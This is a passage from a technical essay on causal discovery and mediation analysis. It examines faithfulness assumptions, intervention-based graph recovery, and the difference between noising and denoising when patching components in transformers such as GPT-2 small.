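If this holds and the data include an intervention on every variable, the method recovers a valid causal order. Its accuracy falls gradually with fewer interventions. When each variable has a 50% chance of receiving one, a bound proved by Chevalley and colleagues implies that the method puts at most a quarter of the edges in the wrong order on average. But a causal order doesn't determine the graph, since the chain and the graph with the added arrow both have the order A, B, C.

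Cancellation still breaks the assumption. In the cancelling model, no intervention on *X*₁ alone changes the distribution of *X*₃, even though two directed paths connect them. Chevalley and colleagues show that a linear model with randomly drawn coefficients satisfies the assumption with probability one when ε is zero, but Meek defended causal faithfulness in the same way, and the argument is no more reassuring here for systems whose effects evolved to cancel. They also analyse a relaxed version in which an intervention must affect its target's direct effects, but its more distant effects may cancel. The gene example violates even this version, because C is a direct effect of A and still doesn't respond.

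### Most immediate children

Mazaheri and colleagues weaken the assumption further. They call the variables whose distributions change under an intervention its change set. The conditional change set of A given B contains the variables whose distributions change when we intervene on A with an intervention on B already in place. "Conditional" here means that we set B by intervention, not that we compare cases that share a value of B.

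They then define a most immediate child of A as a variable that A affects directly and by no other route. In the gene example, B is a most immediate child of A, but C isn't, because A also affects it through B. Any variable that has direct effects has at least one most immediate child, because the direct effect that comes earliest in the causal order is always one. Any other route to it would have to pass through an earlier direct effect, and there isn't one.

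Pinning variables can create new most immediate children. If we pin B, A can reach C only through the direct arrow, so C becomes a most immediate child of A. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the assumption that changing a variable always changes its most immediate children, whichever other variables we have pinned. It doesn't require a change in variables that the changed variable reaches by several routes, because the effects along those routes can cancel.

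In a linear model, the assumption concerns only individual arrows, not sums of routes. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that if we require each detectable shift to be at least λ times the size of the intervention, the assumption holds exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value. The arrangement of eight parallel mediators from the previous section has 16 arrows. If we draw their coefficients in the same way, the chance that at least one is too small is 1 − (1 − λ)¹⁶, which is about 1.6% at λ = 0.001 and 15% at λ = 0.01, compared with at least 64% and 99.9% for strong faithfulness.

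### The algorithm on three variables

Mazaheri and colleagues base an algorithm on this assumption, and it uses no independence tests. Suppose the gene network has the coefficients of the cancelling model, so that each unit of A raises B by 1 and directly raises C by 0.5, while each unit of B lowers C by 0.5. The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Intervene on each variable alone. Changing A changes B but not C, changing B changes C, and changing C changes nothing else. Draw A → B and B → C.
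2. Take the transitive closure, which means adding an arrow wherever a directed path exists. This adds A → C.
3. Test each arrow by pinning the other candidate causes of the variable it points to. B has no other candidate cause, and it responds to A, so A → B stays.
4. Pin B and change A. C now rises by 0.5 per unit, so A → C stays. Pin A and change B. C falls by 0.5 per unit, so B → C stays too.

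The algorithm recovers all three arrows, whereas PC lost one and reversed another. If A had no direct effect on C, the first two steps would have produced the same candidate graph. But C would not have responded in step 4, so the algorithm would have deleted the arrow from A to C.

The second step protects the method from cancellation. A's effect on C was invisible in the first round, but A visibly affected B and B visibly affected C, so A → C still became a candidate. This also works in larger graphs because, under intervention-immediacy faithfulness, a chain of visible responses links every variable to everything it can affect. The closure therefore contains every true arrow.

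### How many variables must we pin?

For *n* variables with no hidden common causes, the algorithm recovers the whole graph using on the order of *n*² interventions. With ten variables, it needs at most 10 single interventions and 45 pinned comparisons. Some of these comparisons may involve fixing as many as *n* − 1 variables at once, which is a harder requirement than the number of interventions.

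A second version of the algorithm changes at most *k* variables per intervention. Before testing an arrow, it looks for the smallest set of variables that blocks every other route between the two endpoints. It runs the test only if this set has fewer than *k* members, because the intervention must also change the suspected cause. Otherwise, it keeps the arrow.

The algorithm outputs what Mazaheri and colleagues call the *k*-robust transitive closure. This is the true graph plus an extra arrow between any two variables whose indirect routes we can't block by holding fewer than *k* other variables fixed. With *k* = 1, we can't hold any fixed, so every indirect effect also appears as a direct one. For the chain A → B → C, *k* = 2 is enough to rule out a direct arrow from A to C, because we can hold B fixed. If one variable affects another only through eight parallel mediators, we need to set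 nine variables at once, the cause and all eight mediators, to rule out a direct arrow. With a smaller *k*, the algorithm can't distinguish the graph with that arrow from the graph without it.

Observational data can then help remove the surplus arrows. The interventions have already shown the order of the variables, and in a linear model with a known order, cancellation no longer makes independence tests misleading.

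### How well does it work in simulation?

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the limited version on 30 random linear graphs, each with 10 variables and an expected 25 edges, with coefficients between −1 and 1. They drew 1,000 observational samples and 1,000 samples per intervention. Each intervention reset a variable to a distribution centred on δ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. They compared the method with PC, using interventions to orient its edges, and with IGSP, which searches over causal orders using both interventional data and independence tests. They scored each method by structural Hamming distance, the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to reach the true graph.

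With weak interventions (δ = 1), all the methods made about the same number of errors. At δ = 5, the new method did better than PC and IGSP if it could set two variables at once. At δ = 2, it had to set three to do better. Its best result was about 4 errors, with δ = 10 and no limit on how many variables it could set at once. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it could add interventions on chosen sets of variables, while PC and IGSP used the shared single-variable data.

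Another set of runs, meant to test the methods under cancellation, showed a much larger gap. PC and IGSP made roughly 15 to 19 errors at every intervention strength, while the new method made about 6 at δ = 5 and 4 to 5 at δ = 10. But these runs only restricted the coefficients to between −0.1 and 0.1, without setting any routes to cancel exactly. A route through one mediator then has a strength of at most 0.01, so it could fully cancel only the weakest tenth of direct edges.

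A simpler explanation for the results is that the edges are weak and the interventions are strong. With 1,000 samples, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.03, so PC would miss many edges of this size even if nothing cancelled. An intervention with δ = 5 turns a coefficient of 0.05 into a shift of 0.25, more than five times the standard error of the comparison. The runs therefore show mainly that strong interventions can detect weak edges, while the evidence that the method resists cancellation comes from the proof. Allowing the method to set more variables also made little difference here, because the effects were too small for the pinned tests to detect reliably.

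Another comparison varied the coefficients and the intervention strength δ, with 20 graphs for each combination. The method could set two variables at once, and it then used observational data to remove surplus arrows. It made about 4 to 6 errors, around half as many as either competitor, when the upper limit on the coefficients was at least 0.5 and δ was at least 5. PC did better only where the coefficients or the interventions were weakest.

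All of this evidence comes from synthetic data. The tests also could detect only changes in a variable's mean, so they would miss an intervention that altered only its spread. Mazaheri and colleagues note that a more general test would fix this.

### What pinning can still miss

Intervention-immediacy faithfulness allows routes to cancel, but it can fail even when only one route exists. In the earlier example, a bell rings when two fair coins match. Setting either coin alone doesn't change the chance of a ring, so the first step of the algorithm finds no responses and the closure adds nothing. If we pinned the second coin at heads and then set the first to heads, the chance of a ring would rise from one half to one. But the algorithm pins variables only to check arrows it has already proposed, so it never runs this experiment and returns a graph with no arrows.

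The value at which we pin a variable matters too. In an example Eberhardt takes from Woodward, petrol affects whether a car's motor starts, but only if the battery has charge. If we pinned the battery at "dead", we would wrongly conclude that petrol has no direct effect. Woodward's definition avoids this because it requires only that the effect appear at some pinned value. Mazaheri and colleagues assume that only one intervention is available for each variable, so their method depends on that intervention leaving the effect visible. This problem can't arise in a linear model, because the value of one cause never changes the effect of another.

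Hidden common causes create a similar difficulty, and the guarantees exclude them. Eberhardt constructs a chain *x* → *y* → *z* and a version with an added arrow *x* → *z*, in which a hidden variable *u* affects *x* and *z*, and another, *v*, affects *y* and *z*. All five are binary. Suppose we pin *y* at 1 and *u* happens to be 1. Changing *x* from 0 to 1 then lowers the probability that *z* = 1 from 0.80 to 0.65 if *v* is 1, and raises it to 0.90 if *v* is 0. Since *v* is 1 in 40% of cases, the average is

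$$0.4 \times 0.65 + 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.80$$

and the effect disappears. With *y* pinned, only one route from *x* to *z* remains, so there are no opposing routes to separate. Eberhardt shows that the two models give identical results under every hard intervention on *x*, *y* and *z*, alone or in pairs. A soft intervention on *y* can distinguish them. If we raise the probability that *y* = 1 from 0.80 to 0.85 when *x* and *v* are both 1, *y* begins to carry information about *v*, and the two effects no longer average out among the cases where *y* = 1. However, Eberhardt observes that such a precise adjustment is much easier to describe than to carry out, and that not every soft intervention on *y* would work.

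All of these methods also take the variables as given. Zhang and colleagues show that this can mislead us when we observe only mixtures of the true variables. Suppose *X* affects *Y* with coefficient 1, but we measure *Y* and the difference *Y* − *X*. A soft intervention that shifts *X* moves *Y* and leaves the difference unchanged, while one that shifts *Y* moves both measurements. We would naturally infer that the second intervention acted on the difference, which then affected *Y*, and that the first acted on *Y* alone. This puts the target of the second intervention before that of the first, reversing the true order, even though *X* and *Y* themselves satisfy interventional faithfulness.

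## Do the assumptions of causal discovery hold among a network's activations?

In nearly all the examples so far, each variable had some randomness of its own. Two people with the same anxiety and weight can still differ in blood pressure. A network's activations have no such randomness, because each one is an exact function of the prompt. This lack of randomness violates causal faithfulness even when no effects cancel.

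### How exact functions hide an edge

Take a chain *X* → *M* → *Y* in which *X* is the roll of a fair die, *M* is the remainder when we divide *X* by 3, and *Y* is 1 if *M* is 0, and 0 otherwise.

| *X* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *Y* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The PC algorithm starts with an edge between each pair of the three variables. All three pairs are dependent overall, so it keeps every edge at first. It then tests each pair for independence given the third variable.

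- *X* and *Y* given *M*: once we know *M*, *Y* is constant, so PC correctly deletes their edge.
- *M* and *Y* given *X*: if *X* is 4, then *M* is always 1 and *Y* is always 0. Constants are independent of each other, since *P*(*M* = 1, *Y* = 0 | *X* = 4) = 1 = 1 × 1. The same holds for every other roll, so PC wrongly deletes this edge too.
- *X* and *M* given *Y*: if *Y* is 0, *M* could be 1 or 2, and *X* tells us which. The edge stays.

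PC returns one edge between *X* and *M* and leaves *Y* unconnected, although *M* completely determines *Y*. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the general form of this example, in which only the first link has to be deterministic, so PC would still miss the edge between *M* and *Y* if *Y* were noisy.

The result is worse if the chain loses no information. If *Y* were *M* + 1, knowing *Y* would fix *M* as well, so *X* and *M* would also be independent given *Y*. PC-stable would then delete all three edges at once, while ordinary PC would keep whichever one it tested last.

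Meek's argument that violations of faithfulness have probability zero doesn't help here, because every network lies in the zero-volume region of parameter space that the argument doesn't cover. Each activation is an exact function of earlier ones, so its conditional probabilities are all 0 or 1, whatever the network's weights are.

Leaving the prompt out of the data doesn't avoid the problem either. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, which will rarely be identical for two different prompts, so knowing them exactly would usually be enough to identify the prompt and therefore every other activation. In practice, tests based on partial correlations remove only the linear part of a relationship, so they would still find some dependence. The amount would depend on how nonlinear the network is.

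Grouping variables can avoid some of the trouble. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that exact relations among the numbers inside a vector can violate causal faithfulness even when it holds between whole vectors. This is a reason to treat a head's output as one variable, though that output is still a function of the prompt.

### Discovery methods for deterministic relations

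Some methods, such as greedy equivalence search (GES), search for the graph that best fits the data instead of testing independences one by one. GES scores each graph by its fit, with a penalty for extra arrows. The score uses the logarithm of the variance that a variable's causes leave unexplained. It fails when that variance is zero, according to *DGES*, causal-learn's documentation for an open-source implementation.

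*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, 2024) proposes a modified search called DGES. It first looks for the smallest sets of variables in which one is a function of the others, such as height, weight and body mass index. The implementation finds these sets from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, since an eigenvalue of zero means that some combination of the variables never varies. DGES then runs a greedy search that takes the sets into account, followed by an exhaustive search among only the variables in the sets and their neighbours. This limits the computation when few variables are deterministic. In a network, every activation belongs to such a set once the data include the prompt, so the exhaustive search would have to cover the whole graph.

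*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Nafea and colleagues, 2022) drops the usual requirement that each observed variable have its own source of noise. It gives conditions under which its algorithm recovers the causal structure, but it assumes that every relationship is linear, whereas attention and MLPs are nonlinear.

Determinism can also be useful. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that some effects can be calculated from observations only if we know that certain variables are functions of their causes. We don't need to know the functions themselves. However, this result assumes we already know the causal graph, and in a network we could measure the effect directly by intervening.

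### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, argue that causal graphs are the wrong way to represent variables that are exact functions of others. Suppose *Y* is the average of a list of numbers *X*, and *Z* is *Y* plus noise. Then *X* is independent of *Z* given *Y*, and *Y* is independent of *Z* given *X*. In any graph, two d-separations of this form would imply that *Z* is independent of *X* and *Y* together, which is false. So no graph satisfies both the Markov condition and causal faithfulness for these variables.

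Their alternative defines independence by structure instead of by probability. It describes each outcome as a combination of independent factors, such as separate coin flips. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

The bell that rings when two coins match shows the difference between structural and statistical independence. The bell's history contains both coins, so it overlaps with the first coin's history, and the bell and the first coin are structurally dependent. They are statistically independent when the coins are fair, but only by accident. If the second coin landed heads 51% of the time, the bell would ring 51% of the time when the first coin landed heads and 49% of the time when it landed tails.

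Conditioning can make independent factors dependent. If we learn that the bell rang, we can then infer something about either coin from the other, so the history of each expands to include both. With this adjustment, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given that third variable under every distribution that keeps the factors independent. This extends the corresponding theorem for d-separation to variables that are functions of one another. It assumes finitely many factors, each with finitely many values.

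The framework represents the die example correctly. If the roll is the only factor, then *M* and *Y* both have empty histories given *X*, because *X* determines them. They are therefore independent given *X*, and we don't have to delete any arrow to represent this. But without conditioning, *X*, *M* and *Y* all have the same history, so we can't tell from the model that *M* comes between *X* and *Y*.

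A different choice of factors can reverse the order. One variable counts as earlier than another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. We could describe the roll by two independent factors, its remainder and whether it exceeds 3. The history of *M* then contains only the remainder, while that of *X* contains both factors, so *M* counts as earlier than *X* even though we calculated *M* from *X*. For IOI prompts with independently chosen names, places and objects, this ordering would sort heads by which of those features they depend on and could disagree with the order of the layers. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural networks as a possible application but do not develop it.

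### The prompt as a common cause

The prompt is a common cause of all the activations. Two heads in the same layer can't affect each other, but if both respond to a repeated name, their outputs will be correlated across prompts. Papineau's example of social class raised the same problem. An epidemiologist can measure class and adjust for it, but can't be sure that no other common cause remains.

In a network, we can run the same prompt twice and change one head in the second run. Any difference in later activations must come from that change. This also solves the problem in Eberhardt's example, where a hidden variable made opposite effects average to zero. In a network, the hidden variable could only be some feature of the prompt, so holding the prompt constant would reveal each effect separately.

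Intervening also solves the problem of determinism. In the die example, *M* is always 1 when *X* is 4, so no observation can show what *Y* would do if *M* were different. If we leave *X* at 4 but set *M* to 0, *Y* changes from 0 to 1, and we recover the missing edge. However, this intervention creates a combination of values that no input produces.

### When do components screen off the input?

Interventional screening off means that changing *X* no longer changes *Y* once we hold the mediators fixed. In a transformer, it is easy to find mediators that do this. Suppose we save the whole residual stream after layer 5, at every position, during a run on one prompt, and then insert it into a run on another prompt of the same length. The model will output exactly what it did for the first prompt, because the later layers have no other input through which the second prompt could affect them.

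This is true at every layer, for every behaviour, and even in a network with random weights, so we learn nothing from it about how the model performs a task. For the IOI prompt about Mary and John, which has 14 text tokens, the mediator would consist of 14 × 768 = 10,752 numbers, but a useful claim has to be about a small set of components.

A small set will almost never screen off the input completely, because the residual stream carries information around it. But we can measure how much gets past. Let *Y*(*x*) be the logit difference on the clean prompt and *Y*(*x*′) the logit difference on the counterfactual prompt. We then run the counterfactual prompt with a set of components *C* pinned at their clean values, *C*(*x*), and calculate

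$$r_C = \frac{Y(x',\, C = C(x)) - Y(x)}{Y(x') - Y(x)}$$

An *r* of 0 means the set screens off the change of prompt, and an *r* of 1 means pinning the set made no difference. The whole residual stream at any layer always gives 0, and the empty set always gives 1. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit comes from a different experiment, in which they fixed the heads outside the circuit and let those inside respond to the prompt.

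### What would it cost to search GPT-2 small?

The intervention-only algorithm of Mazaheri and colleagues doesn't need independence tests, so determinism doesn't rule it out. We can estimate what it would take to recover a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (all figures here are our own calculations).

The first stage changes each head alone, which takes 144 interventions. The second tests pairs of heads while pinning the others. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other, so the second stage needs at most 9,504 tests, 144 for each of the 66 pairs of layers. With 1,000 prompts, the two stages would take about 9.6 million forward passes, which is feasible for a model of this size. The largest tests would pin the 120 heads in the ten layers between the first and the last.

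Unlike biologists, we can also record what each later head computes from the altered stream and then reset its output to the clean value before the network uses it. One run then measures a head's direct effect on every later head, so the second stage needs only 132 runs per prompt, one for each head outside the last layer.

The number of possible edges rises quickly if we make the variables smaller. Treating each head at each of 14 positions as a separate variable gives 105 pairs of positions for every pair of heads, because information can't flow backwards through the text. That makes 9,504 × 105, or about a million, possible edges. And if we let the MLPs respond, any effect that passes through one will look like a direct connection between heads.

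### Why a threshold decides the graph

Even if we could run every test, we would find an effect in nearly all of them. A head in GPT-2 small writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional residual stream, and a later head's values are unaffected by changes within a 704-dimensional subspace. Since 64 + 704 = 768, these two subspaces will share only the zero vector unless the weights are specially aligned. Almost any change in the first head's output therefore changes the later head's values, and the later head attends at least slightly to every unmasked position.

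Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, makes the same point about networks in general: intervening on single neurons links each one to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. The algorithm would return all 9,504 edges of the original wiring graph at a threshold of zero, and none at a high enough threshold. It recovers a smaller graph only because we have decided which effects are too small to count. A threshold can also hide an important edge if other heads compensate for the one we changed.

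The quantity we threshold also matters. The algorithm measures how much one head changes another, but a large change in a head may not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", so we have to measure effects on the task to recover a task graph.

### Causal discovery on attention weights

A few researchers have nonetheless applied causal discovery to trained networks. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, use an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden common causes. The variables in their graph are the tokens of a single input, so the graph doesn't show which components mediate the output.

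The method takes the attention matrix *A* from the last attention layer, in which each row contains the weights that one text token gives to the others, and treats *AA*ᵀ as a covariance matrix. Consider an example with three text tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.375 \end{pmatrix}$$

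The third text token's attention weight on the first is 0.25. But once we control for the second token, the covariance between the first and third is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.25)/0.5 = 0, so the algorithm removes the edge between them. Its result therefore differs from reading connections directly off the attention weights. To justify removing the edge, Rohekar and colleagues assume the causal Markov condition, causal faithfulness and a linear Gaussian model.

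They tested the graphs by using them to explain how BERT, an earlier language model, classified film reviews. For each review, they looked for a small set of words whose removal would change the classification. On reviews of 60 text tokens, their sets contained 3.5 words on average, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights directly. This is good evidence that the graph helps to find influential words, but it doesn't test the individual arrows, because a graph with several wrong arrows could still lead to a small set.

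A follow-up by Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, applies the idea to a GPT model trained on real games of Othello and chess. On sequences of random legal moves, the model was more likely to produce a legal next move when the method assigned high confidence to the structure it found in the attention weights. This correlation might arise only because confidence and the chance of a legal move are both higher on sequences that resemble the training games.

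### Causal discovery on activations

Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, work with activations but intervene only on the input. Their method, Tracer, replaces input features with a baseline value and records how every layer responds. It then merges neighbouring layers whose activations are sufficiently similar and treats each group as a causal node. Adjacent groups are causally linked by definition, so the order of the layers determines much of the graph, and the similarity threshold determines the rest. Diallo and colleagues report that the graphs can help to compress networks without much loss of accuracy. If so, the merged layers were probably redundant, but that doesn't show what any of them contributes to a particular decision.

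In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) explain the outputs of image classifiers by intervening inside the network. To explain why a network recognises a 3, for example, they start from the output for that digit and remove the connections leading to it from each node in the last hidden layer. They keep the nodes whose removal significantly lowers the score, then look for nodes in the previous layer that affect those, and so on back to the input.

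Ahmad and colleagues call an effect significant if it passes a statistical test at the 5% level, so their graph depends on the number of images. Even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough data. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations would fail the test with 1,000 images but pass it with 2,000. As a check, they measured how often the same nodes reappeared across repeated experiments on four architectures. This tests whether the method is stable, but not whether the graph is correct, because the method could make the same mistake every time.

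Bleher provides a stronger check by building two small networks by hand, so the right answer is known in advance. Each network takes a point in the plane and outputs its quadrant. The method suppresses a group of neurons by gradually changing the input until their activations fall, so every intermediate state is one the network could produce. It adds a link if another neuron's activation changes by more than a set margin. Because the method can suppress several neurons together, it can detect joint effects that interventions on single neurons miss.

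In one of these networks, the first links to appear correctly connected the neuron for each quadrant with the two earlier neurons that detect the signs of the point's coordinates. But the links ran in both directions, and a later neuron can't affect an earlier one. This is probably because moving the input changes both the earlier and later neurons, making the input a common cause, as the prompt was. The links show which neurons change together as the input moves, which isn't enough to show that one affects another.

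The results were fairly robust to the choice of margin but varied with the set of inputs. They agreed with three established circuit-finding methods on the edges that both approaches can represent. The trained networks produced structures with up to 365 links and groups of links, compared with at most 23 for the handmade networks. However, a large and intricate graph is not evidence that a network has learned anything, because networks with random weights produced structures of similar size. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant.

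## What does patching a component measure?

The gap between a component's noising and denoising results can be measured, and it depends on how the component's effect changes with the state of the rest of the network.

### Noising, denoising and interaction

Let *x* be the clean prompt, *x*′ the counterfactual prompt and *M* the component. *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) is the output, such as the logit difference, of a run on *x* in which *M* takes the value it has on *x*′. The two effects are

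$$\text{noising} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$$

Noising and denoising both compare the clean value of *M* with its counterfactual value, and differ only in the prompt that the rest of the network is processing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

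Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x', M(x)) + Y(x')$$

So the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. A positive interaction means *M* makes more difference when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the gap with logic gates. Suppose the output depends on *M* and one other component, both of which are on for the clean prompt and off for the counterfactual one.

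| Gate | *Y*(*x*) | *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) | *Y*(*x*′, *M*(*x*)) | *Y*(*x*′) | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With an AND gate, switching *M* off breaks the behaviour, but switching it on does nothing while the other component is off. With an OR gate, either component is enough, so switching *M* off leaves the behaviour intact. Noising alone therefore misses both inputs to an OR gate, and denoising alone misses both inputs to an AND gate.

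AND gates occur in medicine too. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither works without the other, so the drug has neither a direct nor an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, but it still cures patients.

A large denoising effect can also overstate what a component does by itself. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, both words and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

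### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Papers on patching often call their measurement the natural indirect effect, but the term has two meanings. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) defines it by withholding a drug from a patient and giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. If we treat the drug as the clean prompt, this is the denoising effect.

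Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use the same name for the noising effect. They trace both effects to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called the noising effect the total indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele kept "pure" for denoising but used "natural" for noising, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow him. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, since they keep the "nurse" prompt and insert the neuron's value under "man". Their "natural indirect effect" is therefore what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

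The word "pure" can also mislead, because both measurements depend on which prompt the rest of the network is processing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that noising includes the interaction in its estimate of a component's effect, while denoising isolates the effect through that component. This is correct once we fix which prompt is clean and which is counterfactual. But if we swap the labels, the old noising effect becomes the new denoising effect with its sign reversed, and the interaction stays the same.

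The total effect of changing the prompt divides into three parts:

$$Y(x) - Y(x') = \text{denoising} + \text{direct} + \text{interaction}$$

Here the direct effect is *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*′), the change in output when the input changes from *x*′ to *x* but *M* stays at its counterfactual value. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction, which is 0 + 0 + 1 for the AND gate and 1 + 1 − 1 for the OR gate. The interaction depends on both the component and the rest of the network, so assigning it to either one is a convention.

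### Why human studies need an untestable assumption

To measure either effect in a patient, we would need an outcome such as *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)), which combines the drug with the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken without the drug. No patient can be on and off the drug at the same time. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) calls such an outcome a cross-world counterfactual because it combines what happens under two incompatible treatments.

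A larger trial doesn't help. Suppose nobody recovers without the drug, everybody on the drug takes aspirin, and half of the patients off the drug take it too. On the drug, half of the patients would recover only with aspirin and the other half only without it. Trials can establish all of these proportions, but the noising effect depends on how many patients on the drug would recover if the only ones who took aspirin were those who would have taken it without the drug.

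Everyone would recover if the patients who take aspirin anyway are the ones who need it, and nobody would if they are the ones it harms. Half of the patients recover on the drug as things are, so the average noising effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in the first case and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in the second. The trials would give the same results in both cases, so they can't determine even the sign of the effect.

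Researchers usually get past this by assuming cross-world independence:

$$Y(x, m) \perp M(x')$$

Under this assumption, how patients would respond to the drug and a given amount of aspirin is unrelated to how much aspirin they would take without the drug. In the example, half of the patients would then recover, and the noising effect would be zero. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure that the assumption holds.

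The cross-world independence assumption can also fail in studies that look well designed. Robins and colleagues imagine an observational study and a randomised trial of ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness. In the observational study, people choose whether to take the drug. In the trial, a clinic also offers treatment for its side effects. People who readily accept medical care are more likely to choose ivermectin in the observational study, and would be more likely to use the clinic in the trial. Nothing confounds the effect of ivermectin on eyesight within either study, but the choice people would make in one is related to how they would fare in the other. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) also gives a practical case where the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of mediator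 and outcome.

Pearl noted that measuring natural effects in people would require testing the same group twice, which is rarely feasible. But we can rerun a network on the same input, so *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) is the output of a patched run. We can average *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) over many prompts without assuming anything about how its parts are related.

### A bypass around every component

Another difficulty in mediation analysis does carry over to networks, though in a different form. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a job-search workshop that might reduce depression by helping people find work. The workshop also raises participants' confidence, which helps them find work and improves their mood directly. To isolate the effect that passes through employment, confidence would have to be at its raised level when it affects employment and at its original level when it affects mood. Such a variable,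 called a recanting witness, lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator. When one is present, ordinary experiments can't recover the effect along the path of interest.

The residual stream is a recanting witness for every component of a transformer, because it both feeds the component and bypasses it. Patching can still give the component one version of the stream and the bypass another, so we can measure a path-specific effect that we can't measure in people. The component's output and the bypass may still interact, because later layers may combine them nonlinearly.

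Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for its size. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream after the component into the final output. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

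where *H̄* contains the second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the stream in the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the interaction can be large only if the component changes, its bypass changes, and the later layers respond to the combination in a curved way. If their response is a straight-line function of the stream, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

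The formula also implies that the interaction shrinks faster than the effects as the prompts become more alike. Consider a smooth version of the OR gate, Ψ = *m* + *b* − *mb*, where *m* comes from the component, *b* comes from the bypass, and both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt. If both are 1 on the clean prompt, the denoising effect is 1 and the noising effect is 0. If both are 0.1 instead, the denoising effect is 0.1 and the noising effect is 0.09, so the two are nearly equal even though the function's curvature is the same.

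### Why close prompts hide the interaction

This explains why the interaction attracted little attention at first. Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising such causal methods in 2020. The 2020 experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. The counterfactual prompt changed only "she" to "he".

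Vig and colleagues recognised that their direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect only if the noising and denoising effects were equal. They compared the noising and denoising effects for every head and every sentence, and fitted a line with a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00 that explained 78% of the variation. This supports ignoring the interaction on average for these prompts, but interactions could still be substantial in particular heads or sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the prompts.

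The same work also showed signs of strong interactions. When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, using changes such as "nurse" to "man", the individual effects summed to 4.0, whereas patching all the neurons together reproduces the total effect of about 112. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which was the relative change in a ratio of probabilities. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 alone, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. The two effects would add if they were measured on the logit difference, which is the logarithm of this ratio. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the output measure as well as the network.

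Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how much the choice between noising and denoising matters by ranking all of a model's heads by each effect. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | What changes in the counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
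| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The gender that one word implies | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | 0.513 |
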